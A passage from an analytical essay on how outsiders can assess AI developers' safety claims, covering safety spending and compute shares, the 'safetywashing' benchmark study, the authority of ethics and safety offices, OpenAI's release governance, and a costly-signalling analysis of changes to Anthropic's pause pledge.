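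### A third of research budgets

The most prominent proposal for a general standard is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety. The work they wanted included making AI systems more honest and easier to oversee, understanding how they reach their outputs, and testing them for dangerous abilities.

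A third of the budget means one dollar for safety for every two spent on everything else. Safety spending would grow with the company's budget, which avoids the problem with OpenAI's fixed quantity. But what counts as safety spending is still open to argument. OpenAI's 2023 announcement lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, as a current technique for alignment. The same method also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use and so easier to sell. A company that counts all of this work as safety could approach a third without starting any new projects.

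Managers and researchers can also reasonably disagree about which work deserves the money. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach that, by Kahn's account, would emphasize testing models under development much more than theories about controlling future ones. Under that approach, a large testing department counts as a serious investment in safety, but someone who thinks today's methods will fail on much more capable systems would give it far less credit.

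Spending ratios have other weaknesses:

- They measure effort rather than results. If a team finds a way to run its safety tests at half the cost, its company's ratio goes down.
- Companies differ in what they need. One that trains the most powerful models in the world creates risks that a company adapting somebody else's model may not.
- Money can arrive faster than a company can use it well. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, and a company that has to triple its spending within a year will be tempted to rename existing projects.
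- A third is a judgement about priorities. It doesn't come from a calculation of how much risk each additional dollar would remove, so a company spending 30 per cent isn't clearly reckless and one spending 35 isn't clearly safe.

These objections are reasons not to use a ratio as a pass mark, but they are less persuasive as reasons to keep the figures secret. If a company applied the same definition every year, outsiders could at least see whether safety's share was rising or falling. Very low figures would be informative under almost any definition. If a company's own generous count put safety at 3 per cent, classifying human feedback differently would not bring it near a third.

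### What the available figures show

In September 2026, Anthropic began to publish figures on how it divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report this division, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and notes that compute is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips.

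News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. Business Today presents it as the share of compute for AI-driven research that went to safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6 to 12 per cent for safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research itself accounted for 12 per cent of research compute, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety work. The 6 per cent figure, on which the reports agree, is the better one for comparing Anthropic with another developer.

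That figure covers only 13 to 20 July, and one large training run starting or ending that week could have changed it a good deal. It is also a share of research and development compute, which presumably excludes the compute that serves customers. If research and development took half of the company's compute, safety would have taken about 3 per cent of the total. Anthropic also decided for itself what counted as safety work. Still, it reported the compute it had used, which is the evidence missing from OpenAI's pledge.

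OpenAI gave another 20 per cent figure in 2026, which is easy to confuse with the earlier one. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that it is the additional compute OpenAI needs to monitor models as they run, as a share of the compute used for the activity being monitored. If that activity took a tenth of OpenAI's total compute, monitoring would add only 2 per cent to the total. The article's headline, however, suggests that AI companies now devote a fifth of their resources to alignment.

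| Figure | What counts | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20% (2023) | Superintelligence alignment; in the 2024 reply, AI safety generally | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years |
| OpenAI, 20% (2026) | Monitoring models as they run | Compute for the activity monitored | Varies with the workload |
| Anthropic, 6% (2026) | Safety work | Compute for AI research and development | One week in July |

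No two of these percentages have the same denominator, so ranking the companies by them would be a mistake.

Money given to outsiders is easier to trace. In February 2026, OpenAI promised $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that another organisation administers the grant and that OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects receive money. The recipients can therefore confirm whether the money arrived. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit side of the company, expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year. But TechRadar's *AI will also present new threats to society* lists the purposes as life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", without giving an amount for each. Counting the whole sum as safety spending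 would therefore include research into diseases. The foundation also only expects to invest this money, which is weaker than promising to do so.

Most information about staff comes from departures and transfers. By August 2024, nearly half of the people at OpenAI who worked on the safety of highly capable future systems had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Their departure indicates a loss of experience, but the size of the safety staff afterwards is unclear without the number of new recruits.

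By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company was moving engineers to safety work while it postponed training its next flagship model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens had already left work on expanding the models' capabilities and that more than 100 other employees were moving. For comparison, Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide. The transfers look very large beside that number, but Anthropic's new posts include compliance and safeguards, which a count of researchers might leave out. Amodei also didn't say in the announcement what share of all staff work on safety, or whether the engineers will stay in those posts once training resumes.

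Published research is a rough check on whether staff and compute produce anything. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, sorts 80 papers on safe AI development into nine approaches. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The study also identifies two newer approaches that academics and civil society groups were exploring but on which none of the three companies had published. Such a list can reveal neglected subjects that a spending total would hide, but it misses work that companies keep private, sometimes for good reasons such as security. A company can also raise its count by splitting one result into three papers.

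### When better capabilities pass for better safety

Anyone who counts safety papers or safety spending has to rely on labels, which can be wrong even when nobody is lying. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Steven Basart, Adam Khoja and colleagues, examines this problem in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. The title refers to presenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as progress on safety.

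They began by collecting dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined these into a single capabilities score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results that best captures the differences between models. This score accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the results. They then ranked the same models on a safety benchmark and measured how closely that ranking matched the ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the more capable model always does better on the safety test, zero means that capability doesn't help to predict the order, and minus 100 per cent means that the order is reversed.

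Scores on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with models' capability. The correlation was about 80 per cent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. It was much weaker for tests of resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The correlation was negative for a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, on which more capable models generally looked more dangerous.

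A company that trains a larger model can therefore expect a better score on TruthfulQA without spending anything on safety. If it credits its safety programme for the improvement, that explanation may be false even though the score is real. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how strongly a new safety benchmark correlates with capabilities, and that they concentrate on safety problems that won't be solved just by making models more capable.

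The finding describes models available in 2024, and the correlations may differ for later ones. A property that correlates highly with capability can still matter, since people are better off with a model that doesn't repeat falsehoods, whatever the cause. And a correlation across many models doesn't show that every improvement came from capability, because a safety team could raise a model's truthfulness without making it better at mathematics.

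An assessor can credit the team fairly by comparing the same model before and after the team's work, or by comparing models of equal capability. If models at a given level usually score 70 on a safety test and one company's model scores 78, safety work is a plausible explanation for the extra eight points. These comparisons still favour work that raises test scores. Guarding a model's weights against theft won't raise its score on any of these benchmarks, so a company that allocated its safety budget by benchmark results would have little reason to pay for that protection.

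## Whether the people in charge of ethics and safety can stop anything

A company can pay for a large safety team and then release a model against the team's advice. To learn whether the team matters, an outsider has to find out what happens when it objects.

### Three conditions of power

Biddle and colleagues' article on ethics washing is mostly about ethics offices, by which they mean any unit that works with a company's other units, including research and development, to bring its AI into line with ethical values. Examples include Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use. They call an ethics office symbolic if it advertises that it promotes ethical values but doesn't promote them. They argue that an office is more than symbolic if and only if it has power inside the company.

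They take their account of power from *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), by Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, which looks at departments rather than at forceful individuals. Departments depend on one another, and a department gains power when others need something that it controls. As Biddle and colleagues apply the theory, an ethics office has to meet three conditions:

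- It copes with uncertainty. An AI company can't be sure whom a product will harm, or how users and regulators will respond to it. An ethics office copes with this uncertainty if it influences what the company develops and releases. Writing reports about the risks is not enough.
- It is hard to replace. Its members need to understand ethics, know enough about AI to spot the technical decisions that could hurt people, and work well with engineers who prize speed. If another department or a contractor could do the same, the company can easily manage without the office.
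- It is central. Its work connects with the work of many other units, and the company's main business would quickly suffer if the office stopped working.

An office needs at least a little of each, and it has more power the more fully it meets them.

The team that runs a developer's chips is clearly central to the company, because training would stop without it. It is much harder for an ethics office to become central, since closing it might even speed up releases. Biddle and colleagues describe three kinds of pressure that could make the office indispensable. Customers and campaigners could demand ethical conduct, governments could require it, or investors and hard-to-replace employees could threaten to leave without it. For example, if a law bars a company from selling a product without an assessment that only the ethics office can produce, closing the office would halt sales. Biddle and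 colleagues concede that such pressure is hard to sustain, especially on a company run for profit.

Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, tested the theory using questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities, and found partial support for a modified version. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argues that the theory is still open to the kinds of criticism made of earlier theories of organisations. The evidence is therefore too weak to support "if and only if", but the conditions are still a useful guide to what an assessor should look for.

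### Google's council of 2019

Biddle and colleagues use the advisory council that Google dissolved after nine days as an example of a symbolic office. Walker (2019) introduced its eight members in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. They included a former US deputy secretary of state, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Piper (2019) also lists military uses of AI and its usefulness to authoritarian states among the council's subjects in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*.

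These subjects involved plenty of uncertainty, but the council would have had no part in deciding what Google did about them. Its recommendations were not binding, so the company's engineers would have had to cope with the uncertainty as before.

The council's members may have been harder to replace, because they brought knowledge of philosophy, diplomacy and economics that an engineering team is unlikely to have. But Walker presented the council as a complement to the internal processes Google already had for applying its principles. When Google closed the council, it said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions, which suggests that it could manage without the council.

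The council failed most clearly on centrality. No product needed its approval, and it could hardly have kept up with product decisions by meeting four times a year. Biddle and colleagues conclude that even if the council had operated for longer, closing it would arguably not have significantly disrupted Google's work.

The dispute that ended the council was about its membership. Thousands of employees published an open letter calling for the removal of Kay Coles James, the Heritage Foundation's president, over views they described as anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. A council of eight uncontroversial people would have lasted longer, but it would have had no more power to stop anything.

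The Google employees who wrote the letter had power over the company because it can't build its products without them. Within days, they helped to close a body that had no power to block products. KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reports that Google gave in to the backlash.

### What ethics workers described

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes ethics work at large technology and consulting companies. Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and two colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. The smallest of the companies had about 6,000 employees, so we can presumably learn little from the study about OpenAI or Anthropic, which were much smaller at the time.

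Most of the ethics workers found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but they lacked the authority to require changes before a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior managers set launch dates that left little of either to spare for ethics work. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch. Product teams often consulted the ethics workers only after training a model, when changes were hardest to make.

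The ethics workers therefore relied on persuasion. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on each team before presenting his results. These methods could work, but they depended on personal relationships that were often broken up by reorganisations. One intern had three bosses in three months. Speaking up was also personally risky, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

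A small minority described something closer to real authority. Their companies required an impact assessment early in a product's development, and if it identified a sensitive use, a committee had to review and approve the product. This gives ethics reviewers a role that doesn't depend on their charm or on who manages the product.

The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six people are far too few to represent the industry, but a team can't be central to product managers' work if they have never heard of it.

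The study can't show how common any of these arrangements were, because it relied on a small group of people who were willing to talk. It also predates most of the safety frameworks now in use. But it is good evidence that an office can employ sincere, skilled people and still lack the power to make anyone listen.

### Whether a weak office can still do some good

The persuaders in the interviews sometimes succeeded, so it seems harsh to call an office symbolic because it lacks formal power. Biddle and colleagues discuss a version of this objection. Suppose an ethics office only puts up posters about social responsibility, and a researcher who reads one considers an effect of her work that she would otherwise have ignored.

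Biddle and colleagues accept that this could happen. They say only that a powerless ethics office is performative and that ethics washing commonly happens this way, not that every company with such an office is ethics washing. This reply avoids accusing the company unfairly, but it doesn't fully explain why the office counts as performative. They begin with a broad idea of power as the ability to influence people to do something they otherwise wouldn't. The posters have a little power in that sense, even though the office that printed them fails the three conditions.

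When an ethics or safety office is weak, an assessor can describe what it achieved and what it had no authority to do. Writing "The office persuaded two teams to change their training data but could not delay a launch" is fairer than calling the office "symbolic", and more useful to somebody deciding whether to rely on the company.

### Offices that have power and still fail

A company can engage in ethics washing even if its ethics office has power. Biddle and colleagues describe three ways this can happen.

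An under-resourced office acts on its values but is too small for the company it oversees. It might review early research projects but not finished products, or make systems easier to explain but have nobody left to work on bias. An office's budget and headcount are the best clues to whether it has this problem.

An ethics or safety office may enforce its rules only until they become inconvenient. For example, it might let a system skip review to meet a deadline. The people involved may sincerely believe that the system is safe. Most of the office's record will still look good, so an assessor should find out which systems skipped review and whether they were the ones the company most wanted to launch.

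A co-opted office promotes ethics in some matters and helps hide wrongdoing in others. For example, it might make sure researchers get informed consent from the people they study, while covering up misconduct that would cost the company money. Giving such an office more power could make things worse.

The co-opted office also casts doubt on the claim that power is sufficient. An office that used all its influence to conceal misconduct could be central, hard to replace and very good at managing uncertainty for the company, yet promote no ethical values. Biddle and colleagues' example avoids this problem because the office still does some good. An assessor who finds that an office has power should therefore also ask what it uses that power for.

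### Questions to put to a company

Biddle and colleagues turn their account into a set of questions for journalists, researchers, auditors and regulators. These are some of the main ones:

- Is it a genuine ethics office? What values does it promote, and does it turn them into specific requirements for other units? Can employees report problems to it in confidence?
- Does it have power? Do some projects need its approval? Can it refuse, and has it ever done so? Do other units follow its requirements consistently?
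- Can it monitor the company, and can anyone monitor it? Does it have enough money and qualified staff? Who judges its performance, and can managers dismiss its members? May current and former employees criticise the company freely?

The first two groups of questions help to identify a symbolic office. The third helps to identify one that is under-resourced, selectively committed or co-opted, though Biddle and colleagues say this group needs further development. They offer the whole set as a starting point. An investigator can put the questions to the company, study its records, observe its work, or send it a complaint and see how it responds.

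An ethics or safety office's record of refusing projects is probably the most revealing evidence of its power. A documented refusal that managers respected is strong evidence that the office can stop a project. A record without refusals is harder to interpret, because the office may approve everything, or teams may have dropped risky ideas that they expected it to reject. An investigator can tell which by asking what projects changed after a review and comparing the plans from before and after.

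### What a company's silence shows

Many companies won't answer such questions, or will reply with a link to their marketing. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics owes its critics answers, so responses like these are evidence of ethics washing. Further facts can overturn that inference. Biddle and colleagues leave open what silence shows about a company that has never advertised its ethics.

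A company's silence is stronger evidence of a symbolic office if few companies with powerful offices would also stay silent. Suppose an assessor thinks a company is equally likely to have either kind. If four in five companies with symbolic offices would ignore the questions, but only one in five with powerful offices would, silence raises the probability of a symbolic office from 50 to 80 per cent. If three in five companies with powerful offices would ignore them on the advice of cautious lawyers, the probability rises only to 57 per cent. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the inference is safest when a company has no obvious innocent reason for refusing to answer.

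Trade secrecy is a good reason for a company to refuse some questions, such as those about an unreleased product or how it tests whether a model helps people make weapons. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, allows the company to redact published test results to protect intellectual property or safety. But a competitor would gain little from knowing who can refuse a release, and OpenAI discloses this in the same document. A company's refusal to say who has that authority is therefore more suspicious than a refusal to describe its test methods.

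Legal caution can justify withholding more information, because opponents could use almost any statement about internal procedures in court. But a company that has advertised its ethics office has already accepted some of that risk. It can often give a partial answer, such as how many projects the office refused last year, even if it won't discuss a particular product. A company that explains what it is withholding and why deserves less suspicion than one that doesn't reply.

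*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* draws on 25 interviews, though the researchers contacted more than 150 people. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers about intellectual property, or worries about privacy, and others gave no reason. A refusal is not necessarily a sign that the person's employer was ethics washing. But companies write the non-disclosure agreements, and Biddle and colleagues ask whether a company enforces agreements that restrict criticism. If it does, its employees' silence is some evidence against the company.

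Biddle and colleagues say at one point that an unsatisfactory response gives "good reason" to believe that a company is ethics washing, and later say only that it gives a reason. The second version is easier to defend, since silence may also come from an overworked press office. A fluent answer is not conclusive either, because a company with a large communications department can write a polished description of a process that doesn't exist. An assessor should therefore look for records that support the answer.

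### Who can block a release today

OpenAI sets out its decision-making rules in an appendix to its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Before a release that the framework covers, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the test results and safeguards. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

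The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one year at a time. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* points out that the framework doesn't name the members, so outsiders can't judge their qualifications from it. Under the framework, leadership can also make decisions without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster".

The board, which is above the chief executive, has a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* gives the committee, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) mentions only the committee when it describes this authority, while the framework gives the board the power to reverse a decision. This wording leaves unclear whether the committee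 could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

| Body at OpenAI | What it can do about a release | Can the chief executive override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards | Yes |
| Board's Safety and Security Committee | Demand reports, review decisions and delay a release, perhaps only with the board's support | No, according to the published rules |
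| Full board | Reverse a decision or order a different course | No, according to the published rules |

The Safety Advisory Group does well on parts of Biddle and colleagues' test. It copes with uncertainty by judging whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are good enough, and it is involved in every release that the framework covers. But the chief executive can choose new members each year and go ahead without the group, so releases could continue if the group stopped working. Since the test requires only a little of each condition, the group probably has some power and is more than symbolic, but it can't stop a release.

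OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and the company promises to publish its reasons for major releases. A chief executive who overruled a clear warning would therefore risk a dispute with staff. This deterrent is weakest when the group's advice is unclear, which may be common when tests are inconclusive.

There is a reasonable case for letting the chief executive halt a release without the group, because a dangerous model would need to be withdrawn quickly and waiting for a committee could do harm. This doesn't justify going ahead with a release alone, and OpenAI could still require the group's consent for that. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the group. OpenAI could reply that the chief executive answers to the board for the whole company, and that the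 board is the proper check.

The board is a stronger check than the advisory group, at least under the published rules. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the board's committee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, no longer sits on it. But company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations, so it depends partly on information from the people whose decisions it reviews. Outsiders would learn more from one documented case of the board delaying a release that the chief executive wanted than from the wording of the rules.

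OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet laws in California and the European Union, leaves this arrangement in place. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough. The framework refers readers to the same appendix for details of who decides on deployment, so the chief executive still has the final say on whether the risk is acceptable, subject to the board.

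Less is clear about the other three developers. The Future of Life Institute, whose index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, says that safety frameworks from leading companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, sometimes lack clear decision authority. Its most specific criticism is that it could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives. The company made this harder to find out by removing its councils' names from its framework. A body with a veto may exist, but outsiders can't check whether executives respect the veto without knowing which body holds it. The institute recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and submit to independent audits.

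The index's advice to Meta doesn't identify anyone who could block a release over executives' objections. It criticises the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways, which it says undermines a reasonable whistleblowing policy. This makes it harder to judge whether safety staff have any power, because employees are often the only people who could reveal that managers had ignored a safety warning. If they can't speak freely, outsiders may never learn that anyone objected.

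The index's recommendations for Anthropic also don't address who can halt a release. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with a comparatively detailed safety framework that includes commitments to third-party audits. An auditor might reveal that managers had overruled a safety warning, but this wouldn't give safety staff the power to stop the release.

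## Whether the promise holds when keeping it is costly

Most safety promises require no sacrifice when a company makes them. A developer that promises to stop training if its safeguards aren't ready gives up nothing until a model becomes too capable for its existing safeguards. By then, stopping may mean losing customers, investors and its lead over competitors. Outsiders have to decide before then whether to rely on the promise.

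### Why a cost can make a promise believable

A careless company can say that it cares about safety as easily as a careful one. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, starts from the more general problem that people can't credibly reveal what only they know if others know they have a reason to misrepresent it.

*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, shows how employers could distinguish productive applicants from unproductive ones without observing productivity directly. In his model, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Each unit of education takes effort equivalent to 0.5 in wages for the productive worker and 1 for the unproductive one. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The productive worker gets the education, because effort equivalent to 0.75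 raises his wage by 1. The unproductive worker doesn't, because the same raise would take effort equivalent to 1.5. Employers can then trust the diploma, even if the courses taught nothing useful, because earning it takes more effort for the unproductive worker.

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) addresses another problem, that someone may make a promise sincerely and later prefer to break it. If others can foresee this, they won't rely on the promise. Schelling's remedy is to make the promise impossible to break or attach a penalty to breaking it. He observed that companies benefit from the right to be sued, because few people would lend to a borrower they couldn't take to court.

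AI companies face both problems. Outsiders don't know how much a company cares about safety, and a company that cares a lot today may be under more commercial pressure in two years.

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies these ideas to AI. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it doesn't follow through, and describes four kinds:

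- Tying hands means committing oneself in front of an audience, for example by publicly promising to test models.
- Sunk costs fall at the start, as when a company builds large testing facilities.
- Instalment costs fall later, as with continuing checks on how data centres use their chips.
- Reducible costs also fall at the start, but the sender can earn them back. Investing in models that people can interpret is one example.

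One of CSET's case studies, on the release of language models, says Anthropic took on an instalment cost by holding back its first Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable one. Anthropic presumably lost early customers by waiting, which would not have happened if it had only announced that it was being cautious. But it stopped waiting once a competitor released its model, and Anthropic's later promises also depend on what competitors do.

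*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes assessing a signal's fakeability, or how hard it is to send the signal without taking the action it stands for. A pledge to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards aren't ready is easy to fake until a model triggers it, but withholding a finished model is much harder to fake.

### A model of when firms keep their word

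Suppose a firm gains B if people believe its promise, perhaps by attracting recruits or avoiding regulation. With probability p, the firm will later have to choose between keeping the promise, which would lose it c, and breaking it, which would lose it x. The loss x might include resignations, lost customers and fines. The firm chooses the smaller loss, so it keeps its word only if c is at most x. Its expected loss from making the promise is p times the smaller of c and x, and it makes the promise only if B is greater than that.

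In this example, B is 10 and p is 0.2 for both firms. The sincere firm would lose 30 by pausing, and the insincere firm would lose 100. The sincere firm loses less because it values the safety that the pause brings.

| Cost of breaking the promise (x) | Sincere firm (c = 30) | Insincere firm (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Promises, then breaks its word | Promises, then breaks its word |
| 40 | Promises and keeps its word | Promises, then breaks its word |
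| 80 | Promises and keeps its word | Doesn't promise |

When x is 20, both firms expect the promise to cost 0.2 × 20 = 4, less than the 10 they gain. Both promise, but neither will pause if the test comes. When x is 80, the sincere firm expects a cost of 0.2 × 30 = 6 and promises, while the insincere firm would expect 0.2 × 80 = 16 and does not promise. Outsiders can then tell the firms apart by whether they promise. When x is 40, they can tell them apart only after the test comes.

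The probability of a test matters as much as the penalty. If p falls to 0.05, the insincere firm never expects to lose more than 0.05 × 100 = 5, so it makes the promise however large the penalty is. A penalty of 100 or more would still make it pause if tested, but outsiders would learn nothing about the firm from the promise, which is a weakness of pledges about unlikely dangers.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

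- Outsiders may see through the promise. If they realise that both firms would break their word when x is 20, they will believe neither, and B will shrink towards zero.
- They may also miss a breach. With an even chance of detection, a penalty of 80 deters only as much as a certain penalty of 40, and the insincere firm promises again.
- The firm partly controls p, because it writes the threshold and runs the tests that show whether a model has crossed it.
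- The cost of a pause depends on competitors. A pause that costs 30 when the nearest rival is a year behind might cost 90 when the rival is level, and then even the sincere firm breaks its word at x = 80.
- The firm may be able to rewrite the promise. If rewriting costs 5, both firms expect the promise to cost only 0.2 × 5 = 1. Both make it, and when the test comes both change the text.

Promises unrelated to pausing can also become harder to keep. CNAS (2025) expects that AI companies' voluntary commitments to share information with the US government will probably not be enough as transparency becomes more expensive.

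### Anthropic's pause pledge before and after version 3.0

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a company changing a pledge to pause. The 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

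Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made the pledge explicit. If a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide immediately, managers could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those weren't possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. Until the company met the stronger security standard, it would not train another model of equal or greater capability. Anthropic expected it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete weights.

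A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development only in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defined as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

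| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When must Anthropic stop? | When a model needs stronger security than Anthropic has | When Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and a clear lead, or when all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker |
| Until when? | Until it meets the security standard | Until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk or it loses its lead; or until its safeguards match its competitors' |
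| What if a competitor is careless? | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, if it admits the danger and lobbies for regulation | Anthropic has no duty to delay if the competitor is close behind |
| When must it publish a change? | Before the change takes effect | On or before the day the change takes effect |

Suppose a single competitor is close behind Anthropic and has poor safeguards. Anthropic then has no clear lead and can't say that all its competitors are careful, so neither of its promises to delay applies. This is also when Anthropic would probably lose the most by pausing. Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

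Version 3.0 does add some duties. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company describes as an external body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. These duties make it harder to proceed quietly, but they don't require the company to stop.

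In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which any company can do without promising anything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, repeats that the company can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' replies

The main argument in Anthropic's policy is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

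In its announcement, Anthropic also said it had expected governments to be helping by the time the most demanding safeguards were due, but policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the pledge in name by defining its higher safety levels to be easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit, which deserves some credit because outsiders would have found weakened definitions harder to notice.

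Other statements put more weight on competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", the kind of self-binding that Schelling recommended to anyone who expects to be tempted later.

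Competition makes it more likely that a pause would only give the lead to less careful companies, which would have little value to the public. It also makes Anthropic more likely to lose customers by pausing, even when the pause would reduce danger and may be well worth it to everyone else. Citing competition therefore doesn't establish which of these outcomes the company was avoiding.

Some critics had expected the change. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that policies like Anthropic's would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that training runs costing billions depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. In their view, even a company founded for safety would have to behave much like one that maximises profit.

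In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all AI developers' safety commitments worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The model doesn't include the damage done if other companies' promises also become less believable.

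Another critic, commenting on the 2023 announcement before version 3.0 appeared, called Anthropic's presentation of the policy misleading in practice. The critic argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that the company was unlikely to pause for long enough. The footnote about careless competitors partly supports this reading. If the critic was right, Anthropic gave up less in 2026 than the headlines suggested, but it had also benefited for more than two years from a promise that many people thought was stronger than it was.

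Under the policy's wording, it is hard to say that Anthropic broke the pledge in February. The company had reserved the power to amend the policy, and it says it did so before reaching the levels at which compliance might become impossible. But the pledge failed as a commitment in Schelling's sense, because Anthropic could release itself once it expected the pledge to become harder to keep.

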